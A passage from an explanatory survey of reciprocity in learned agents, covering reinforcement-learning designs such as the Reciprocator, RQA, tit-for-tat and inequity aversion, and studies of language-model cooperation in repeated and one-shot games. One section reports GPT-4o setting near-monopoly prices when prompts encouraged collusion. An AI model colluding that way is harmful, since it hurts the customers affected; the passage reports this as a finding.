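The second row is the most informative. The self-interested learner had no kindness term in its reward, yet it learned to cooperate because the Reciprocator made cooperation more rewarding. This mixed pair avoids the objection that two Reciprocators, both with altered rewards, are no longer playing a social dilemma. The meta-learner took slightly more than its share from the Reciprocator, but far less than it took from the self-interested learner.

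The researchers obtained these results using an exact formula for the value of the repeated game. When they trained agents on sampled rounds instead, the Reciprocator still taught its partner to cooperate, but its own behaviour oscillated. As the partner settled into cooperating, its actions became predictable and their value influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then had little left to repay, so it followed the ordinary reward and began to exploit its partner. Exploitation made the added reward negative and the partner defected more, which pushed the Reciprocator back towards cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

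The oscillation occurs because the program measures kindness against a partner's usual behaviour, so a partner that reliably shares stops counting as kind. Rabin's midpoint would avoid this, since a sharer in the grabbing game has a kindness of +1/2 however often it shares. But the program would need to know which outcomes were possible, and in a complex environment it can estimate a partner's usual behaviour much more easily. Zhou and colleagues estimate this baseline from several past episodes, which slows the problem down and makes the baseline harder for an opponent to manipulate.

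The second test was Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of two colours on a small grid. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents that take every coin they can reach therefore average about zero. Two Reciprocators learned to collect their own colour and averaged about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for an earlier method that models how the opponent learns. A Reciprocator also led a self-interested learner to take more coins of its own colour, and both earned positive rewards. The meta-learner instead held its opponent back by reaching the coins first.

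Both tests involve only two agents, and the researchers set the weight on the added reward by hand, at 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins. They suggest that future agents should adjust this weight themselves, because a poor choice can make an agent focus too much or too little on influencing its partner.

### Switching between goodwill and spite

A Reciprocator has to see its partner's rewards. Morri and colleagues developed a method that needs only the agent's own reward, called Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA). The agent estimates its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place. It first learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its possible actions. It then applies its own value function, Q, with the two roles swapped, and combines the results into two scores:

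cooperative score = Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

defecting score = Q(own action, partner's action) − α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action).

The first action in each bracket belongs to whichever player the agent imagines itself to be, and α sets how much the partner's interests count. The agent learns one policy from each score. The method requires both players to have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order, but their payoffs can differ. It still worked when the researchers gave the players different payoffs in three simple games.

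In a single round of the grabbing game, the cooperative score is the agent's own payoff plus α times the partner's. This is the simple altruist's utility function, so sharing depends on α and not on how the partner behaves. The defecting score makes the agent spiteful. Reciprocity comes only from a rule for switching between the cooperative and defecting policies. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much less it gets from the partner's actions than it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

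Morri and colleagues paired this agent with one trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, to maximise only its own reward. Both agents learned at the same time. The table gives their combined reward at the end of training. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, both receive the lower number, and the player who named it takes 2 from the other.

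| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO agent with switching RQA agent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

The gains in the first two games are large and vary little between runs. The gain in the traveller's dilemma is less certain, because the results vary by about 4 for the PPO pair and 3 for the mixed pair. The switching agent did better in that game with policies trained in advance, reaching 19.3.

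When the RQA agent always followed its cooperative policy in the prisoner's dilemma instead of switching policies, it earned 0.7 and its PPO partner earned 3.7. Their total of 4.4 is more than two PPO agents earn together, but the RQA agent earned less than the 1 it would have received from mutual defection. Switching raised the total to nearly 6 and removed the partner's opportunity to exploit the RQA agent. This is strong evidence that conditional cooperation works better than unconditional cooperation when a partner is selfish and learns from its results.

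The result was less favourable in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Agents can also attack each other with a zap that puts the victim out of action for five rounds. Over the whole of training, RQA agents attempted about 11,000 attacks when two cooperative ones played together, and about 60,000 when a switching one played with PPO. Switching does not explain the whole difference, because an always-cooperative RQA agent attempted about 31,000 attacks when it played with PPO. Both counts with PPO varied greatly between runs.

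The punishment brought no clear benefit. The average combined reward was 18 with the always-cooperative agent, 16 with the switching agent and 14 for two PPO agents, with spreads of 5, 2 and 5 over five runs. These ranges overlap too much to establish which arrangement is best. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less where the main difficulty is coordination, and the game's structure supports this, since an agent that zaps its partner also loses a possible cleaner. The defecting policy may make matters worse because it treats the partner's loss as a gain in itself. Agents in earlier designs punished without this, by pursuing their own interests for a while.

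### Tit-for-tat in games without labelled moves

The switching rule comes from an earlier agent by Lerer and Peysakhovich, who also studied prosocial learners in stag hunts. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) adapts tit-for-tat to games like Coins, where no single move counts as "cooperate" or "defect". The agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses two policies trained in advance: a cooperative one trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting one trained on each player's own reward.

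During play, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the partner's actual move and after the move the cooperative policy recommends. The difference in the partner's reward is the partner's gain from deviating. The agent adds up these gains and, once they pass a threshold, plays selfishly just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation.

Two tit-for-tat agents earned 63 points each in the game Coins, close to the 68 earned by two unconditional cooperators and far above the 2 earned by two defectors. A tit-for-tat agent's partner did 33 points better by cooperating than by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator's partner did 41 points worse by cooperating. It was essential that the agent judged its partner by how much the partner gained. A harsher version, which defected forever after any unexpected move, earned only 2 points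 with a copy of itself because it treated harmless differences in route as defection.

In the game Coins, selfish learners learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed tit-for-tat agent but exploited a fixed cooperator. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in a version of the video game Pong, where learning was unstable.

They also prove when the strategy should work. With perfect estimates, a partner does best by cooperating if

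V(C) − V(D) > d/δ,

where V(C) and V(D) are the partner's values for lasting cooperation and lasting defection, d is the most it can gain from one deviation, and δ is the discount factor. In the wasteful grabbing game, lasting cooperation is worth k/(1 − δ) more than lasting defection, and d is X. The condition becomes δ > X/(X + k), which is also the threshold for grim trigger. In the plain game k is zero, so the condition never holds. The strategy extends ordinary repeated-game punishment to more complex settings, but it does not remove the need for punishment to cost the offender something.

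Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted reciprocity that came in degrees and worked in larger groups. They trained "innovators", which pursued their own rewards, alongside "imitators", which also had a reason to match the innovator's niceness. An action's niceness is how much it raises another agent's expected return above the usual level, much like value influence. The imitator's added reward is

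−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

Multiplying out the square gives twice the product of the two niceness values, minus the square of each. Like Rabin's, the product rewards kindness to the kind and unkindness to the unkind. The squared term for the imitator's own niceness keeps the imitator from overreacting. Rabin's function has no such term, so an agent maximising it chooses the kindest or unkindest response available unless that would sacrifice too much material payoff.

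Eccles and colleagues put one innovator with four imitators in two larger grid games. In Cleanup, agents have to clean a river before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so picking too quickly destroys the supply. In both games, the innovator and imitators earned more than groups of selfish agents. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators followed. Copying the innovator's actions without matching its niceness did not help.

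When the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup and let them keep learning, the agents soon went back to free-riding. Their cooperation had depended on imitators that responded to their behaviour. Baker's agents kept cooperating without their training preferences, but they were never trained further in this way. So a designer who removes a source of reciprocity cannot assume that cooperation will survive further training.

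The imitators did worse in Coins than Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents. Eccles and colleagues think that switching between two distinct policies teaches a partner more clearly than small adjustments do. But their imitators don't need a simulator or an agreed definition of full cooperation.

Others' reciprocity can also teach a self-interested agent to discriminate between partners. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a learner in a population whose members already followed fixed norms about whom to help and whom to rate highly. In each encounter, a donor could give up some reward to give the recipient a larger one, and the recipient then rated the donor. The learner modelled how its choices would affect its reputation and therefore how others would treat it. With no reciprocity term in its reward, it earned 99 per cent of the benchmark for full cooperation.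 Four other learning methods ended up treating everyone alike in settings that called for discrimination. This suggests that a designer can sometimes leave an agent's preferences alone if the agents around it reward good conduct, but somebody still has to establish the norms.

### Training agents to care about equality

The older tradition gives agents a dislike of inequality. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) adapted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to groups of five learners. Agents seldom collect apples at the same moment, so each agent compares running totals in which old rewards fade. An agent loses reward when its total is ahead of another's or behind it, and the researchers treat the first penalty as guilt and the second as envy.

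In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents cooperated without punishment, with two of them regularly cleaning the river. But most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the others' work. Envy worked better in Harvest, where agents could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. One envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that overharvested. The fines used up a large amount of the group's reward, much like the wasteful retaliation in Rabin's sabotage game.

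The preference also helped the agents learn. Depleting an orchard brings immediate reward but does damage later, so a learner struggles to connect the two. Guilt and fines arrive early enough for it to make the connection. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality signal, its benefit disappeared. Cooperation in their experiments therefore depended on when the agents received the signal as well as on what they valued.

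A dislike of inequality can backfire when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years for a previous conviction. If this prisoner betrays the other, he gets five years and the other gets three. An agent that compares only the sentences would conclude that the betrayer had been treated unfairly.

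Demir and colleagues tested ten agents in a Harvest game where half earned 1.5 per apple and half earned 0.5. With Hughes and colleagues' method, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under another method that encouraged equal rewards, low earners attacked high earners to close the gap. Demir and colleagues corrected this by measuring each agent's running reward total relative to the lowest and highest values that agent had reached so far. Both groups then cooperated more, and the attacks on high earners no longer stood out.

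Rabin's kindness function avoids this problem because it compares what a player gets only with what the same player could have got. In the prison example, the victim could have served one year or three, so betrayal has a kindness of −1/2 whatever sentence the betrayer receives. This is an advantage over inequity aversion when agents differ in resources or abilities.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for the partner with concern for equality. For two agents with positive rewards, the utility function is

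U = (α × ownᵖ + (1 − α) × otherᵖ)^(1/p),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' total future rewards, α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and p is at most 1. If p is 1, the agent simply adds the weighted rewards. The lower p is, the more it dislikes an unequal split.

In a version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time, pairs of these agents earned a combined 0.31 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs and 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten trials, while in every selfish pair one agent cleaned and the other benefited without helping. The method also did best in Harvest, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, although this comparison used only one random starting point.

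The settings for these experiments imply different behaviour in the grabbing game. Both experiments give the partner's reward a weight of 0.7. In Cleanup p was 0.2, so in a single round the agent would share with a sharer and grab from a grabber. Its tipping point would be 40% sharers at any stake, so an even mix of sharers and grabbers would move towards sharing. In Harvest p was 0.6, so the agent would share even with a known grabber. Neither agent takes its partner's past behaviour into account, so any resemblance to reciprocity comes from a dislike of unequal splits. The paper notes that its agents tend not to punish free riders.

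*Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Hassanjani, 2023) adds an estimate of intentions. Each agent judges another's intention by comparing how the other's action affected the environment with how its alternatives would have. It then multiplies the result by the difference between their rewards to measure the other's kindness. An agent that is ahead treats this as a sign of the other's kindness and lowers its own reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned 89 per cent more in total than inequity-averse agents and 43 per cent more than agents rewarded for influencing others' actions.

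### What the agents have to observe

These methods differ greatly in how much they need to know about other agents:

| Method | Role of reciprocity | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Preference | The full state, all actions and the partner's rewards |
| Morri and colleagues | Strategy | The full state, both agents' actions and its own reward |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Strategy | The state and the partner's actions, plus both agents' rewards in training and a way to simulate the game |
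| Eccles and colleagues | Preference of the imitators | Others' states and actions and its own reward |
| Lin and colleagues | Learned strategy | Public actions and ratings |
| Hughes and colleagues | None; a preference for equality that also aids training | Everyone's running reward totals |
| Demir and colleagues | None; a preference for equality relative to each agent's range | Visible agents' totals, plus reports about the others |
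| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* | None; a preference for altruism and equality | Everyone's rewards |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Hassanjani | Preference | Others' rewards and the effects of their available actions |

Methods that don't use other agents' rewards usually assume that the agents are alike. Eccles and colleagues' imitators can judge their own niceness only in symmetric games, because they judge it with a model of how the innovator affects them. Morri and colleagues relax this assumption a little by requiring only that the ranking of outcomes match. Outside these games, a partner's rewards are often private and its intentions uncertain, which limits the methods that depend on them.

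### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments uses a constant-sum game like the plain grabbing game. Lerer and Peysakhovich derive cooperation by maximising the players' combined reward. In the grabbing game that total is 2X in every cell, so training would give the agent no reason to share. Morri and colleagues' cooperative policy has the same problem when α is 1. Even if a designer specified sharing by hand, the threat of mutual grabbing would not deter a selfish partner.

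The Reciprocator has a better chance of sustaining sharing because it values repayment for its own sake, but its moving baseline could make sharing unstable. If two Reciprocators learned always to share, their baselines would catch up, and sharing would then have no value influence. The balance would stay at zero, and neither would receive any added reward. Either could then gain a can by grabbing. The other would be inclined to grab back, but doing so once would return the balance to zero, and the first grabber would have had its extra can a round earlier. A fixed baseline might prevent this, but nobody has tested one in this setting.

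The experiments also leave out beliefs about intentions in Rabin's sense. Alamiyan-Harandi and Hassanjani come closest, but they infer intentions from what an agent could have done, without modelling what it expected others to do. This omission would matter in trust games and bargaining, where kindness depends on what the players expect, but not in the grabbing game.

The experiments also don't show whether trained reciprocity carries over to a single meeting between strangers, since the agents learn and play over many steps. Most of these studies measure cooperation mainly by the agents' reward, which wouldn't work in the plain grabbing game because two shoppers get one can each whether they both share or both grab. Researchers would have to count how often both agents held back.

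## Do language-model agents already behave reciprocally?

Many language-model agents already behave reciprocally. Several return cooperation almost every time and rarely cooperate with a partner that has just defected, even though nobody gave them a kindness term. Other models from the same period defect whatever their partner does. For some models, changing the numbers in the prompt affects cooperation more than anything the partner does.

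Researchers usually measure reciprocity in repeated games by comparing how often a model cooperates after each of its partner's possible moves:

reciprocity index = P(cooperate after partner cooperated) − P(cooperate after partner defected).

Tit-for-tat scores 100 percentage points. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores zero. A negative score means the agent cooperates more with partners that have just defected.

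### How 25 models responded to their partners

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) calculated this index for 25 models from seven developers, using 51,906 trials across 38 games. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, all frontier models, played only scripted opponents, once per game.

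The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition but differed in the ten games that tested cooperation: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public-goods games and three other group dilemmas. Across those ten games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. The table shows reciprocity figures for ten models and, where Affonso published them, cooperation rates in the last two of ten rounds.

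| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Index (points) | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 79.9 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 | – | – |
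| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | – | – |

Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every game, so its low rate of cooperation after defection means that it usually stopped cooperating when a partner defected. Its overall rate was high partly because its partners cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds it could respond to, while the partners of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 50 per cent. If Haiku had met as much cooperation and responded to it at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of later rounds instead of 37 per cent, closing almost half of its gap with Opus. However, some of the difference between their partners was a response to how the two models played.

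Affonso also separates "strict reciprocators", such as Opus 4.6, from "grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, which almost never forgive a defection. This distinction is based on very little data, since Opus cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini after about 5 of 181.

Cooperation changed greatly between model generations. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for 3. Among the larger Gemini models, it fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for 3.1 Pro. A company that relies on a model's cooperativeness would therefore have to retest it after every upgrade.

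Cooperative models did not clearly demand less when bargaining. Affonso reports that models demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, whatever their cooperation rate, and concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits, but gives no correlation between them. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the four most cooperative, demanded only 32 to 41 per cent, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. The two traits may be less independent than Affonso suggests.

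### What the last round reveals

The reciprocity index cannot distinguish an agent that values repaying kindness from one that cooperates only because it expects to benefit later. Behaviour in the last round can help distinguish them, because Affonso's prompts announced the number of rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, the last round, so a payoff-maximiser defects. An agent with Rabin's utility function still cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate and would gain at most θ/2 by defecting.

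Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and 41 in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and none in round 10. Affonso cites human cooperation rates of 10 to 20 per cent in the last round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shift towards defection at the end of repeated games, in older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

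Gemini behaves as a payoff-maximiser should against tit-for-tat. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Cooperating with tit-for-tat for all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns the most, 32, while defecting from round 9 onwards earns 30 because tit-for-tat retaliates in round 10.

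Before the last round, Gemini looks much like Opus. It cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, but that figure includes the last round, in which it never cooperated. If its partners cooperated equally often in every round, its rate in the earlier rounds was about 87 per cent, compared with Opus's 92.8.

Opus's 41 cooperative last moves are hard to explain if reciprocity is only a strategy, but Affonso cannot rule out that Opus continued a familiar pattern without using the information that the game was about to end. Gemini's play isn't fully explained either. Two payoff-maximisers who know which round is last should not cooperate in any round, but Affonso did not pair frontier models with each other, so the study does not show whether two Geminis would behave this way.

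Claude Sonnet 4.5 reciprocated almost as reliably as Opus 4.6, but its cooperation fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent in the last round. That drop is hard to explain if its reciprocity reflects a preference, because a wish to repay kindness should not depend on the round number.

Comparing last-round cooperation across games would be a sharper test. In Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas, a player gains between 1 and 4 points by defecting against a cooperator. A reciprocal agent would need a θ of at least 2 to cooperate in the game with the smallest gain, and at least 8 in the game with the largest. Models with a preference like Rabin's should therefore cooperate less in the last round as the gain grows. The published last-round rates combine all the games, so they cannot show whether this happened.

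### A single exchange

A one-shot game avoids the problem of whether a model recognises the last round. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player knows the first player's move. As second player, GPT-4o cooperated 98 per cent of the time after cooperation and 2 per cent after defection. The corresponding figures for human subjects in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger were 31 and 6 per cent. Ordinary self-interest does not explain GPT-4o's behaviour, because there were no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded.

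GPT-4o's reciprocity hardly depended on how much it could gain by defecting. When defecting against a cooperator gained only 5 points, people cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 98 per cent. When it gained 45 points, people cooperated 15 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 90 per cent. Telling the model that each point was worth $5,000 rather than $0.50 made no difference. People behaved more as Rabin would expect, cooperating less as the gain from defecting grew.

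A dislike of unequal outcomes explains this pattern at least as well as reciprocity does. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function with Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt weights to the models' choices. GPT-4o's guilt weight was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. In the game with the 45-point temptation, if its partner cooperated, GPT-4o could get 45 points by cooperating, or 90 by defecting and leaving the partner with 10. With a guilt weight of 0.61, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41 points, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. With the human weight it is worth about 71, so defecting is better. The fitted function has no kindness term, yet it predicts that GPT-4o will cooperate with cooperators and, because its envy weight is positive, defect against defectors.

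Researchers could tell reciprocity from guilt by pairing the model with a partner that has no choice but to cooperate. Rabin's agent would exploit that partner, but an agent with enough guilt would not.

The result also depends on the model and the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game. Tewolde and colleagues also found almost no cooperation in single games, but they had told the models to maximise their own points. When Lu and colleagues used instructions written for human subjects, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated even after its partner defected.

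### Raising the stakes

Rabin's model predicts that cooperation will give way to self-interest as stakes rise. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, varied the stakes over a far wider range than Lu and colleagues varied the temptation to defect. They used a prisoner's dilemma framed as a police interrogation. Each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received none and the other player received 10. They multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

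Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, for ten announced rounds. The researchers assembled the resulting 10,000 pairs and 200,000 decisions in August and September 2026.

At scale λ, a player saves 2λ penalty points by defecting against a cooperator. In a single round, Rabin's agents can therefore cooperate only if λ is at most θ/4. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula instead requires λ to be at least 1/(16Y), where Y is the agent's sensitivity to kindness. The behaviour of payoff-maximisers, simple altruists and inequity-averse agents should not change with scale.

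No single prediction fits all five models. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each model cooperated after cooperation than after defection, the first for its partner's moves and the second for its own.

| Model | Cooperation at scale 0.01 | At scale 1 | At scale 1,000 | Effect of partner's last move | Effect of own last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | +24.3 | +28.8 |
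| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | +14.1 | +27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | +16.9 | +57.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | −9.5 | +74.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | +18.9 | +69.0 |

From the smallest scale to the largest, cooperation rose in two models, fell in two and barely changed in Claude. Even the models that moved in a predicted direction did so unevenly. Grok cooperated 91 per cent of the time at a scale of 2, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. A fixed taste for kindness would not produce that pattern. Han and colleagues note that in studies of people, by contrast, changes in real stakes usually have modest effects.

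In the first round, before the partner had done anything, Grok's rate of cooperation varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales, and Gemini's by 37. Most of the larger changes occurred at or below a scale of 1, where the prompts contained unusual fractional penalties. How models process such numbers may partly explain these changes, but in a small test with Gemini, adding a third decimal place changed cooperation by only about one percentage point.

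These results also show a weakness of the simple reciprocity index. Suppose that some pairs of agents always cooperate and others always defect, with each agent ignoring its partner. The index would be 100 points, because partners' moves happen to match. Han and colleagues avoid this by separating the effects of the two players' last moves. Let p(CD) be the chance of cooperating after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. Then

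effect of partner's move = ½[(p(CC) − p(CD)) + (p(DC) − p(DD))]

effect of own move = ½[(p(CC) − p(DC)) + (p(CD) − p(DD))].

The agent's own last move had a larger effect than its partner's in every model, although only slightly for Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5, which appears in both studies, had an index of 63 points in Affonso's games, but its partner's move had an effect of only 24 points in Han and colleagues' games. Different methods probably explain part of the gap, and different prompts and opponents may explain the rest.

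Han and colleagues' design probably exaggerates the effect of an agent's last move on its next. They told half of the agents "You are cooperative" and the other half "You are selfish", and each instruction applied for the whole game. An agent that follows such an instruction in every round seems to be repeating its own last move. Qwen, an extreme case, cooperated 80 per cent of the time when told it was selfish and 7 per cent when told it was cooperative. The researchers suspect that it took "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators.

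The models responded to their partners, but usually not by strict tit-for-tat. Han and colleagues matched each game to the most similar of four textbook strategies. About 95 per cent of the games they labelled tit-for-tat contained at least one move that broke its rule.

### Common funds and shared resources

In larger groups, reciprocity means giving because others give and, often, punishing those who don't. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, although the group as a whole gained.

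Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier study (18.3). GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and DeepSeek-V3 14.3. The reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through problems before answering, gave less, with averages from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run.

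People in the earlier study punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama seldom had anyone to punish, because almost none of their agents kept most of their tokens. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether they would give up some of their own payoff to punish a free rider, as Rabin's agents would.

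Llama's generosity is surprising because in Affonso's study the same model cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, and more often after defection than after cooperation. The two studies used different prompts, games and opponents, so either result alone is a poor guide to how Llama would behave elsewhere.

Evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation is mixed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o contributed less often to a one-round public-goods game when prompts made it reason in more steps, and also after it reconsidered its decision. These comparisons use the same model, so they are better evidence about reasoning than comparisons between GPT-4o and o1-mini, which also differ in training.

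But more reasoning did not always have this effect. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. A designer can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model more selfish.

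There is less evidence about how agents divide an existing resource, which is closer to the grabbing game. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation cited by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents draw on a common resource, and smaller models consistently used it up. In one of Affonso's games, each player can take up to 50 units from a shared stock of 100, but everyone gets nothing if the players take more than 70 in total. This resembles the wasteful grabbing game, but Affonso reports only combined results for the ten cooperation games. None of Affonso's 38 games reproduces the plain grabbing game.

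### Training models on a utility function

Designers can change a model's social behaviour by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples they generated by working out the best choices for two kinds of agent. One cared only about its own payoff, while the other also cared about what would happen if everyone acted as it did, an idea the researchers take from Kant.

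Ignoring inequality, the Kantian agent's utility is

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff given what the other is expected to do + κ × own payoff if the other did the same,

where κ is the weight on the moral question. This differs from reciprocity, as the grabbing game shows. If everyone grabs in the plain game, everyone still gets one can, so the moral term gives no reason to share. In the wasteful game, the agent shares with a sharer if κ is at least X/(X + k), the same threshold that patience must reach under grim trigger. It shares with a grabber if κ is at least 1 − k/X, which is always lower. With X = 1 and k = 0.5, an agent with κ = 0.6 would share with grabbers and grab from sharers.

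Lu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models followed their intended preferences more consistently than the original GPT-4o did, and that the training carried over to other tasks. In one task, two models set prices as competing firms. When prompts implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less and the Kantian version charged the least, although both stayed above the competitive price. When prompts emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the Kantian version charged well below it. Cooperation between the two sellers would have hurt their customers, so GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate was a drawback here.

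Fine-tuning may also be more reliable than describing a preference in the prompt. In Han and colleagues' experiment, telling Claude or Gemini to be cooperative raised cooperation at most scales but lowered it at the two smallest.

Neither of Lu and colleagues' utility functions rewards kindness or punishes unkindness. A designer could use the same method to train a model on Rabin's function, but each example would have to specify what the players believed about each other's expectations. The grabbing game would be an easy place to start because the kindness of an act in that game does not depend on those beliefs.

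## Where does the reciprocity assumption fail for learned agents?

Even with kindness in the utility function, sharing in Rabin's model depends on the players knowing each other's options and payoffs, holding correct beliefs about each other and agreeing on what is fair. Two people in front of a supermarket shelf roughly meet these conditions, but learned agents often will not. They may then grab from partners that would have shared, or share with partners that have done nothing to earn it. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use a can worth X = 0.2 and a reciprocity weight of θ = 1.

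### Misjudging what the other could have done

Rabin's model covers only games of complete information, in which both players know all the options and payoffs. Rabin expects incomplete information to change behaviour dramatically, because people judge motives by what the other player knew and stood to gain.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to leave the second can but doesn't know whether the partner could have taken it. A partner that chose to hold back has a kindness of +1/2. A partner whose software has no "grab" command has a kindness of zero, like Rabin's player who cannot defect. If the agent thinks the partner was unable to grab with probability r, its estimate of the partner's kindness is (1 − r)/2, and it shares only if

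X ≤ θ(1 − r)/2.

With X = 0.2, the agent shares when r is at most 0.6. If it estimates r at 0.7, it takes both cans, even from a partner that freely chose to share. An agent that never considers restrictions makes the opposite mistake and gives up a can to repay a favour it never received.

People also judge an offer by its alternatives. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders in an ultimatum game rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Kindness in Rabin's formula also depends on the alternatives. If a proposer keeps 8 of 10 units and expects the responder to accept, the kindness of the offer is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −1/2 when the only alternative was an even split, and (2 − 1)/2 = +1/2 when the only alternative was to keep everything. A responder who believes a false statement about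 the alternative can therefore judge an unkind offer to be kind.

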